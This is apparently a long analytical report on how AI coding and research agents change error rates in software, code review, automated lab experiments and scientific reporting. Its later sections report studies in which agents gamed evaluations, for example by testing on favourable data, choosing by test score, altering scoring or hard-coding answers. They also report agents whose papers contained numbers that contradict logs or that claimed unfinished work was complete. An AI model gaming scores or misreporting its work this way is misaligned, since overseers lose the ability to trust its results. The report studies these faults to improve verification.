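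The studies' findings conflict most directly on security. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) cites an early experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, in which those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. CodeRabbit found that improper password handling, including passwords written directly into the code, was nearly twice as common in AI-assisted pull requests. *Not All Agents Are Equal*, however, found that agents' code was less likely than human code (odds ratio 0.63) to contain a security smell, a pattern that often indicates a weakness. This was partly because agents wrote fewer credentials into the code.

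These results can't both be true of assistants in general. The two studies used different samples and tools, and neither shows how many of the suspicious patterns an attacker could exploit. A lab should therefore scan its own code for exposed passwords, which takes little effort, rather than rely on a general claim that AI code is more or less secure.

At least one good experiment has tested maintainability, or how easily people can change the code later. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and published their plan before they began. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, different developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

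The developers who inherited AI-assisted code did not differ significantly in speed or in the quality of their own code from those who inherited code written without AI. This is a better test of maintainability than counting style warnings, because it measures how hard the code is for other developers to extend. But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and each developer made only one extension. It could not show what happens after an agent has added features for two years and nobody on the team has read most of the code. They name excess code and loss of understanding as risks for later research.

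Mazloomzadeh and colleagues summarise one study that found more redundant code in agents' pull requests and another that linked the use of agents to more complex code. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) notes that most research measures code at a single point in time rather than across several releases, so the long-term effect is poorly understood.

Anthropic has more recently claimed that the code Claude writes for the company was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. This was the view of many of its staff, but the company says there was no full consensus. It reports no comparison in which engineers rated code without knowing who wrote it. Claude was also writing most of the merged code by then, so the staff had less and less new human code to compare it with.

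The claim is mainly about whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. Anthropic's evidence on whether the code works is its report that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than before. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. This is good evidence that Claude finishes more tasks to its users' satisfaction, but weaker evidence about escaped errors, because users don't correct faults they haven't noticed.

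### The assistant as reviewer

Skilled engineers had missed the bugs that caused past claude.ai incidents. In Anthropic's retrospective test, the automated reviewer caught about a third of them. That result is impressive, but a test on known bugs leaves out much of what a team needs to know before relying on the reviewer.

An AI reviewer's catch rate, the share of incident-causing changes it flags, doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose a company merged 10,000 changes, 30 of which caused incidents, and the reviewer flags ten of the 30, a catch rate of one third. If it also flags 1% of the harmless changes, engineers have to read about ten false alarms for every real bug. If it flags 10% of them, the catch rate is the same, but engineers have to read about a hundred, and most would soon stop reading.

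The test also assumes that an engineer would have understood the warning and made the right repair. Someone has to decide whether a vague comment near the faulty line counts as a catch, and a person who already knows where the bug is can easily be too generous. In practice, an AI reviewer can also introduce faults. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) described AI comments that made no sense but looked plausible, which led people to change their code and create new problems.

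Past bugs may also differ from future ones, because the mix of bugs will change as Claude writes more of the code. A reviewer from the same model family may miss the same things Claude missed when writing it. A team can answer most of these questions by running the reviewer silently on every new change for a few months, recording its comments before anyone knows which changes are faulty, and comparing them with the faults that appear later.

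In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied GitHub pull requests from AIDev that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Maintainers merged 68.37% of the 1,176 pull requests with comments only from people, but just 45.20% of the 281 with comments only from review agents. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that agents should support human reviewers, not replace them.

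That advice seems sensible, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it. People may have commented only on the more promising pull requests. A review agent that found serious faults should also lower the merge rate, so a low rate could result from either good or bad review.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the share of useful comments on the 98 pull requests that only agents had commented on and that maintainers had closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it used words related to crashes, security, performance, design or similar problems. On 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful. For 12 of the 13 review agents, the average share of useful comments was below 60%, and for Copilot it was about 20%.

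Keywords are a crude test, since a comment can identify a real bug without using them, or use them and be wrong. Two researchers checked the matches by hand, which helps more with wrong comments that matched than with useful ones that didn't. Chowdhury and colleagues also blame useless comments for the abandoned pull requests, but they did not calculate the same share for merged ones, so it is unclear whether those had better comments. Their study still suggests that many automated comments in 2025 were not worth a maintainer's time. It cites other research in which developers acted on 60% of human comments and, depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments by review agents.

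Newman and colleagues report more recent and more favourable results. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review themselves. Among respondents asked about its effects, 78% thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% that it had made them worse, while 68% reported that speed had improved and 11% that it had worsened.

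In the same survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said they encountered inaccurate comments that often. Another question found that 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. These answers are opinions, and a reviewer who misses a bug along with the AI won't know to report it. People who used AI for review had slightly more trouble than others keeping up with the volume of pull requests, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it.

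The two studies may differ mainly in how people used the tools. Chowdhury and colleagues measured comments that agents posted without any human reviewer, often from tools that are now more than a year old. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 79% of those asked how they used AI said it helped them understand a pull request, and only 23% let it post its comments automatically. Developers rated running several passes or agents on the same pull request as the most helpful way to make AI reviews more precise.

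### Which errors fall and which rise

Simple mistakes visible within a few lines of code probably become less common, at least where AI reviews the code before a person does. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent. Interviews suggested that this was partly because AI now removes many low-level faults. Respondents also tended to say that the same mistakes recurred across pull requests less often than before AI-assisted coding, though interviewees with heavy review loads reported the opposite.

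Code that looks right and passes its tests but is subtly wrong seems to be getting more common. In the survey, 40% of developers said they met such code more often than before, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but introduced a fault in how almost everyone views their mail, which the team realised only after the change had been merged into the shared code. There was weaker evidence that code duplicating something already in the project is also becoming more common. This would fit the studies of redundant code, and an assistant that has seen only part of a large project is likely to make this mistake.

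The survey found no clear change in how often code breaks a project's conventions, with 33% seeing more of it and 34% less. That casts some doubt on CodeRabbit's threefold gap in readability, or at least on whether the gap still exists with newer models.

There are no good public figures for production incidents broken down by who wrote the code, or for faults that no one has yet noticed. The effect of AI review on escaped errors is also unmeasured, because Anthropic's test was retrospective and neither Newman's survey nor the GitHub study assigned reviewers at random. A team could measure it by switching on its AI reviewer for a random half of its pull requests, then counting the fixes, reverts and incidents that follow in each half. The count would have to include fixes that agents make to their own code.

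## Errors at the instrument: assistants that run physical experiments

A lab can't always undo and repeat an experiment the way a software team can revert a faulty change and rerun the tests. An error may ruin a sample, waste a slot on a shared machine, or make the instrument accurately measure the wrong thing. But physical work also allows some checks that don't depend on the assistant's account of what it did. For example, the lab can measure a reference material with known properties, or look at where on the sample the instrument took its measurement.

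### What the language model does in a closed loop

The X-ray experiment at Brookhaven was a closed loop, in which programs used each result to choose the next measurement. Claude agents wrote and changed the programs in the loop, but Luthra and colleagues left the numerical work to established scientific software. Bluesky moved the sample and ran the detector, SciAnalysis turned each scattering image into curves and peak values, and gpCAM chose the next position. The agents looked up material properties in a peer-reviewed database instead of relying on the language model's memory.

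gpCAM uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that takes the values measured so far and predicts the value at every other position, along with how uncertain each prediction is. A further rule scores the positions, and the loop measures the one with the highest score. One of the rules in this experiment, the upper confidence bound, is

score = predicted value + k × uncertainty

Suppose position A has a predicted peak intensity of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and position B has a predicted intensity of 8 with an uncertainty of 4. If k is 1, A scores 11 and B scores 12, so the loop explores B. If k is 0.2, A scores 10.2 and B only 8.8, so the loop stays near the peak it has already found. Which choice is better depends on what the scientist wants to find out.

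If an agent sets k badly, the software still runs without an error message and every measurement is accurate, but the map has too few points where the scientist needs them. Validated software prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it can't detect wrong instructions from the agent.

### Faster set-up and less time to read the code

One scientist needed about two hours to set up each of the three sessions, with the first autonomous measurement coming after 113, 100 and 133 minutes. Luthra and colleagues say that a basic autonomous experiment at this beamline used to take roughly six hours to set up, and that such work normally requires three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimization.

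Luthra and colleagues give no records for the six hours, and the tasks were not the same. The analysis and steering in the third session were more advanced than in a basic experiment and took 84 minutes to set up, which makes the agents' time saving look smaller than it was. But their estimate that a basic set-up would now take one hour is probably optimistic, because they added up the shortest time for each stage (16 + 13 + 16 + 5 = 50 minutes), and no single session was the fastest at every stage.

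The agents may have saved more time once the experiment was running. The scientist asked for 23 changes to the loop, such as a new objective or search region, and the changed loop typically made its first measurement 22 minutes after the request. Such changes used to take a few hours each, and complex ones could wait months for the next slot at the beamline.

To do this, the agents changed about 27,000 lines of the loop's code over the three sessions. One person could hardly have read all of that carefully while running an experiment, so the scientist had to judge much of the code by what it did.

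### Who made the errors and who caught them

Luthra and colleagues traced most of the 392 corrections in the transcripts to whoever had made the mistake. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the session, and caught 41–48%. It also sent 67–72% of the messages, so it had the most opportunities to do both. The table gives the combined counts for all three sessions.

| Error introduced by | Errors | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by specialist agents |
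|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 26 | 66 | 53 |
| Unknown | 36 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 392 | 57 | 176 | 159 |

The agents caught 85% of these errors. The scientist caught only 57 of them, but some of those had got past the agents and were affecting the measurements. At one point the scientist noticed that the loop had drifted towards areas where the nanorods stood upright in a hexagonal pattern and away from areas where they lay in layers. The agents then found a bias in the rule for choosing positions. Another time, the scientist spotted an odd orientation value, which the lead agent traced to the wrong image. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist looked at plots and checked whether the results made physical sense.

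The minimum-step error is the clearest case. The lead agent correctly confirmed a setting of 0.01 mm, but the points stayed on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent reading the same setting would have reached the same wrong conclusion, but the scientist could see the wider spacing on the live map.

This fault probably did little harm, because the X-ray beam was about 0.1–0.2 mm wide and neighbouring measurements overlapped at either spacing. The same kind of fault in an exposure time or a furnace temperature could ruin a sample. A short program could have flagged a possible fault by calculating the distances between measured points and reporting that none was below 0.05 mm. This would not have proved a fault, because the steering program might have had no reason to choose closer points yet. To confirm the fault, the lab could give the steering program invented data that should make it choose two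 points 0.01 mm apart.

Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. The scientist named the wrong data folder, for example, and once said that nobody had collected any data yet when the files were already on disk. The most instructive error was in the distance between the sample and the detector. The scientist gave the nominal distance, and the analysis agent showed that it was inaccurate by using a measurement of silver behenate, a powder whose layers have a known spacing. The powder scatters X-rays into a ring at a known angle, so

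distance = radius of the ring ÷ tangent of the scattering angle

If the lab uses a distance that is 2% too long, every spacing it measures in the sample will be about 2% too large. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the error, because every repeat would contain it.

Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, catching or fixing the error. One participant did all three in only 7–13%. This suggests that the team members checked each other's work, but the figures probably exaggerate how much they did so. The researchers could see only messages and actions, so they couldn't count cases where an agent noticed its own mistake while reasoning and never mentioned it.

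In the second session, the specialists caught 59% of the lead agent's errors, compared with 25–30% in the other two. The lead agent's context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) was much smaller in that session, and the software had to condense its earlier conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The specialists often had to correct the lead agent's descriptions of their programs. Luthra and colleagues think the smaller window may be the reason. If so, a lab could avoid some of these errors by having the lead agent reread the current files before describing them.

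All these numbers come from one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform. The errors counted include typos and tentative estimates as well as serious faults. A Claude model did most of the counting, although two OpenAI models confirmed 79% and 84% of the correction histories in full. The 85% is the agents' share of the errors that someone caught, not of all errors made.

### The A-Lab dispute

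An earlier dispute shows what can happen when an automated lab misreads its measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, tried 353 recipes. Models trained on published syntheses proposed ingredients and temperatures. These models were much narrower than today's assistants. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays, and software estimated which compounds were present. If the target made up half or less of the product, the lab tried another recipe.

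The original article claimed that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that it had made no new materials. They examined the 36 compounds that the article classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help, and found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of them. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly. Three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystal structures.

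The most common problem, in 24 cases, was that A-Lab had no evidence for the arrangement of atoms that would have made the material new. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel atoms in a regular, repeating order. Chemists have long known of a material in which the same atoms are mixed at random. The ordered version should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but A-Lab's data had none.

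For some other targets, the ordered and random versions have nearly identical X-ray patterns, so this measurement could not have distinguished them. Five of A-Lab's products were probably closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues argue that to establish a new material, a lab must show both that its data fit the prediction and that known materials, or mixtures of them, fit less well. They conclude that automated analysis of powder X-ray data was not yet reliable enough for this.

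Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (January 2026) that they had reanalysed the data by hand and that reviewers had checked the new analysis. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so they now claim success for 36 of 57 targets. These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined. The corrected article describes the materials as new to the prediction platform, but not necessarily new to science.

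This concedes most of the argument about novelty, but the two groups still seem to disagree about what the robots made. The A-Lab team counts 4 cases out of 40 (10%) in which the automated analysis reached an unsupported conclusion. Leeman and colleagues would put the figure much higher. Part of the gap arises because the A-Lab team counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. That standard may be good enough for a lab that only needs a powder with a certain composition, but not for one that claims to have found a new crystal structure.

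In the A-Lab dispute, the poor fits to the X-ray data were a verification problem, which better analysis could have solved. The rule for choosing "new" targets was a validation problem. It selected predicted compounds that were missing from a database of known structures, but according to Leeman and colleagues, that database omits many known compounds, especially disordered ones. A-Lab could therefore have made a known compound by following this rule, even if its robots and analysis had been perfect.

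### More experiments and repeatable experiments

Self-driving labs have since become more varied and productive. Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle (2025), in *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis*, describe MINERVA, a lab that automatically made, purified and measured seven materials from five very different classes. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of A-Lab that uses language-model agents and works with materials that air would spoil. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that a lab called Rainbow carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals and scaled up production 30-fold.

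A large number of syntheses doesn't show how closely two runs of the same recipe agree, and a lab needs to know this before it can trust the loop's choice of the best recipe. If 20 recipes all have a true average yield of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, and the loop tries each recipe once, the best result will be about 69% on average, purely by luck. The loop will then report a nine-point improvement that doesn't exist, and it may go on to search similar recipes for further gains.

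Repeating the winning recipe several times would expose this, because the average would fall back towards 60%. The lab should also repeat one ordinary recipe throughout the campaign. If its yield slowly falls, the cause may be a worn part or an ageing ingredient, and recipes tried late in the campaign will look worse than they are.

### AI help for people at the bench

In most labs, people still do much of the physical work, and an assistant can only advise them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this advice helps beginners. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the production of a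 virus, because the study was about whether AI could help novices misuse biology.

The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

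AI may have helped modestly with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely across all the tasks, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes some harm as well as a large benefit.

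In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents (chemicals for a reaction). People with AI asked for their materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A beginner may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, whereas the scientist at the beamline could see that a fit had no peak under it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

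The models in this trial are more than a year old, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, so the trial is poor evidence of what current models can do. It is better evidence that a high score on written biology questions does not necessarily predict performance at the bench.

### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Experienced scientists also hold back because they could lose a lot from an error in a physical experiment. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research in fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion and biochemistry, and this was the barrier they mentioned most often. One neuroscientist spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices to implant in their brains, and the surgery can take eight hours or more. If bad advice kills a rat, he loses all that work. A fusion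 researcher said that a team may get only ten chances to take a measurement and can't get a wasted one back.

The neuroscientist weighs the time that AI saves against the time he would lose if it were wrong. We can write this as

largest acceptable added risk = time saved ÷ time lost if the experiment fails

Advice that saves one hour on an experiment that took 1,000 hours to prepare is worth taking only if it raises the risk of failure by less than 0.1 percentage points. For code that takes two hours to repair, saving the same hour would justify an added risk of up to 50 percentage points. So a scientist can sensibly use an assistant for all of her code but not for surgery. But the assistant could also reduce the risk, for example by noticing a missing step in a protocol, and then it would be worth using even if it saved no time.

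The people Hou and colleagues interviewed mostly behaved in line with this. They commonly used AI for programming, planning and writing. When they used it for physical work, they usually chose problems where a mistake would do little harm, such as finding the right blade to cut acrylic or working out why a graphics card had failed. Some also avoided AI at the bench because clean rooms ban phones and laptops, or because wireless signals can disturb recordings from electrodes.

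Twelve interviews, mostly with people early in their careers, can't show how common these views are or how often AI advice ruins experiments. The scientists may be overestimating the risk, but they have good reason to demand strong evidence before taking that risk. Engineers face a similar decision when they send a chip or a machined part to be manufactured, because a finished part is harder to change than code.

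### Checks before, during and after a run

A lab should start by testing the whole measurement on something it already understands, such as silver behenate for an X-ray instrument. For pipetting, Hong and colleagues had participants dilute a dye and then measured how much light each sample absorbed. To pass, participants had to be within 5% of the reference value and keep the variation between repeats to 5% or less. A lab could give a pipetting robot the same test. The test needs both limits because a robot that always dispenses 8% too little would pass if only the variation were checked.

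Software that identifies materials also needs to be tested on samples that do not contain the target, because samples that do contain it can't reveal false positives. The A-Lab team could have run its analysis on X-ray patterns from known compounds and mixtures made from the same elements. If the software had reported the new target in many of them, the team would have learned before publication that a good fit was weak evidence that the target was present.

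When an agent changes the control program, the lab should do a dry run with the beam off or with an expendable sample. Luthra and colleagues suggest smoke tests, short runs to see whether a program works at all. These might not have caught the minimum-step error, since the program ran normally. During a dry run, someone should therefore compare the positions, temperatures or volumes the program produces with the ones the scientist asked for.

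Safety limits should not depend on the assistant. At Brookhaven, motor limits were the main protection against unsafe movements, and the scientist could disconnect the agents from the beamline at any time by closing a single program. The agent that operated the beamline was also very cautious and asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. A lab shouldn't count on this caution, because a new model or changed instructions could make the agent less careful. Frequent trivial requests may also lead people to approve everything without reading it. Luthra and colleagues recommend accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for judgment calls and actions that affect safety.

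An agent can keep every motor within its permitted range and still overexpose a delicate sample. To prevent this, the lab needs a separate program that tracks total exposure and closes the shutter when it reaches a maximum. A similar program can limit how much of a scarce reagent a robot uses, or how long a furnace stays above a certain temperature.

During the run, the scientist should have a live plot of the raw measurements as well as the agent's summary. The plot should show where and when the instrument took each measurement and mark failed fits instead of hiding them. It helps to write down beforehand what the plot should look like if a new setting works. In the minimum-step case, the scientist would have expected some points less than 0.05 mm apart, and a colleague who knew nothing about the code could have checked for them.

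After the run, someone should check whether the result can be explained without a discovery. For an apparent new material, this means testing whether known compounds fit the data equally well. If they do, the lab should measure something else, such as the sample's chemical composition. If the sample is irreplaceable, the lab should first do all of these steps on a cheap substitute, and let the agent touch the real sample only after the substitute has given the expected result.

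## Checking research results that an assistant reports

At the beamline, the scientist could compare an agent's statements with a live map of the measurements. Someone who reads a finished report usually has nothing similar to check it against. If an agent chose the analysis, ran it and wrote it up, the reader sees only what the agent put in the report.

Human authors also leave things out of their papers, but an agent can try fifty versions of an analysis overnight and report one, and its report can read just as smoothly when half the runs crashed. A reader can question a colleague about an experiment she ran, whereas an agent's report often goes to people who never see the code, logs or files behind it, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues point out in *Beyond fabrication* (2026). Luthra and colleagues, introducing their X-ray experiments, cite three studies of this problem and conclude that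 trust in a result depends on a record of how it was produced.

### What the paper alone reveals

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out a whole machine-learning study without human help. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen it before. The systems had to develop a model that predicts whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule.

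In one test, researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant that something was wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. The researchers were looking for training on the test examples, but the system had instead used only part of the data, or new data that it had generated itself, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

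Test scores also influenced which result both systems reported. Researchers normally choose a model using training and validation data and look at the test data only at the end, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate studies to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A reader of the final paper would see one good test score and would not know about the other four candidates.

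Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for four kinds of fault, using 200 cases for each kind, half of them faulty. The model read either the paper alone or the paper with the traces and code.

| What the auditor read | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, traces and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

We can work out how much a warning from this auditor is worth:

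odds of a fault after a warning = odds before × (share of faulty cases flagged ÷ share of sound cases flagged)

A warning based on the paper alone multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.06. If one project in ten has a fault, the warning raises the probability from 10% to about 10.5%, which is too little to be of much use. A warning that also draws on traces and code multiplies the odds by 2.6 and raises the probability to about 22%. That is an improvement, but most warnings would still be false alarms, so someone would have to read the code before accusing anyone.

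The auditor was a 2025 model far behind current ones. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by hand, because the systems rarely or never made them, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. But the gap remained in a later version of the study, for which *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) reports an accuracy of 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of the work.

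Automated checkers are unreliable even when they have the code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the best models in one evaluation found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. In another, models found nearly all the faults researchers planted in statistical analyses, but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

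*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on harder problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, 135 in all, and submitted their code and logs. The agents had no time limit and were told the rules in advance, including that every number must trace to a log.

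None of the papers met all the scientists' requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check. Many failed for more than one reason.

| Integrity failure | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
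| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The figure of 114 comes from a strict rule, under which a paper fails if it breaks a single integrity criterion. If papers had to meet only 90% of the criteria, every paper from six of the nine agents would still fail. Of the other three, GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

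GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favored its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It put the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on the judge's preference for its own work, but the count of 114 is not exact.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 of the numbers by hand, from 18 papers, to find out what was wrong with them. Of the numbers without proper support, roughly four in five were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest had no source in the files, either because the agent invented them or because it never saved the output.

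Searching the agent's files for a reported number rarely catches the most common mistake, which is presenting a number from the files as something it isn't. The search accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. For example, one paper gave 0.1000 as a result for a particular model. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

An agent can also claim success after an incomplete set of experiments without stating a false number. In one case that Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished. This check took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four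 planned runs were missing. The agent kept relying on this check when it later reviewed its own work. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' traces and found that in 58 the agents had checked their own work too leniently in some way.

### When the agent keeps the score

Hard-coding was rare in those papers, but it can appear when an agent is trying to raise a score. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents published machine-learning models for scientific problems and asked for better results. In a pilot study, the agent received the original code and data and reported its own score. It gamed the evaluation on 5 of the 12 tasks by testing on a favourable part of the data, using the test set to choose between models, changing the scoring method or writing the answers directly into its output.

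Zhong and colleagues don't assume that the agent meant to cheat. Scientific code often lacks a clear definition of the score or a fixed split between training and test data, and an agent that searches hard for a higher score will find these gaps.

For the main study, the researchers repaired the code and data for 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks and first reproduced each published result themselves. The agents could see only the training and validation data. A separate agent scored the agents' models on a hidden test set, and another checked the traces for signs of cheating and flagged no runs.

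To check the auditor, the researchers tested models from three families in that role. The models recognised every known case of cheating from the pilot, and they agreed with one another when they re-examined half of each agent's runs. They could still all have missed a kind of cheating that nobody found in the pilot. The hidden test set is the stronger protection, because an agent cannot pick out the easy examples in data it has never seen. But the study changed the tasks, the code and the scoring together, so it can't show how much each change helped.

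The agents still made progress when outsiders scored their results. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average and Codex by 4.4%, mostly through routine tuning. More than half of Claude's average gain came from two benchmarks, where it improved by 64.4% and 46.4%. On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the published result, but this comparison uses whichever agent had the best test score, so a gain as small as the 1.1% on one protein benchmark could be luck.

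Even an honest outside scorer has to decide how to count attempts in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, appears to solve 20 by cheating, and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if the scorer counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if the scorer excludes them, and 60% if the scorer counts them as successes. Counting cheating attempts as failures shows how often the agent does the work as asked, but it may understate what the agent could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

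METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely with how METR scored cheating. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The two larger figures are also well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Anthropic reports that METR had already placed a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours at the upper end of its range. A single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

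### Two tests of open-ended research

The best evidence in the agents' favour comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic measured the result on a scale with a fixed bottom and top:

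share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80% (invented figures), a method that scored 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had perhaps ten times as long. But a lab can run many agents at once much more easily than it can hire more researchers.

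People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This makes the score more trustworthy than one the agents had written themselves, but it also means the agents didn't have to do a difficult part of the research. More importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found a method that particularly suited the small experiment. Trying many ideas against the same score makes this more likely, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it was the cause.

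Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. But they also know which shortcuts would make an answer uninteresting, and a numerical score may miss this.

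Agents may be much better at raising a given score than at deciding what would count as an answer, which would explain these results. Their judgment also seems to be improving. Anthropic chose 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in a session with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the human's choice in 51% of cases. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor choice, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The rise is more informative than either percentage, although the judge came from the same model family.

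### From the log to the conclusion

A lab can check a reported result by starting with the easiest checks and leaving the hardest question until last. It should first trace each important number to a log, since nobody can rerun an experiment without knowing which one produced the number.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does part of this. It finds entries in the agent's result files with the same value, then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around each entry:

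score = shared words ÷ √(words around the number in the paper × distinct words in the two places together)

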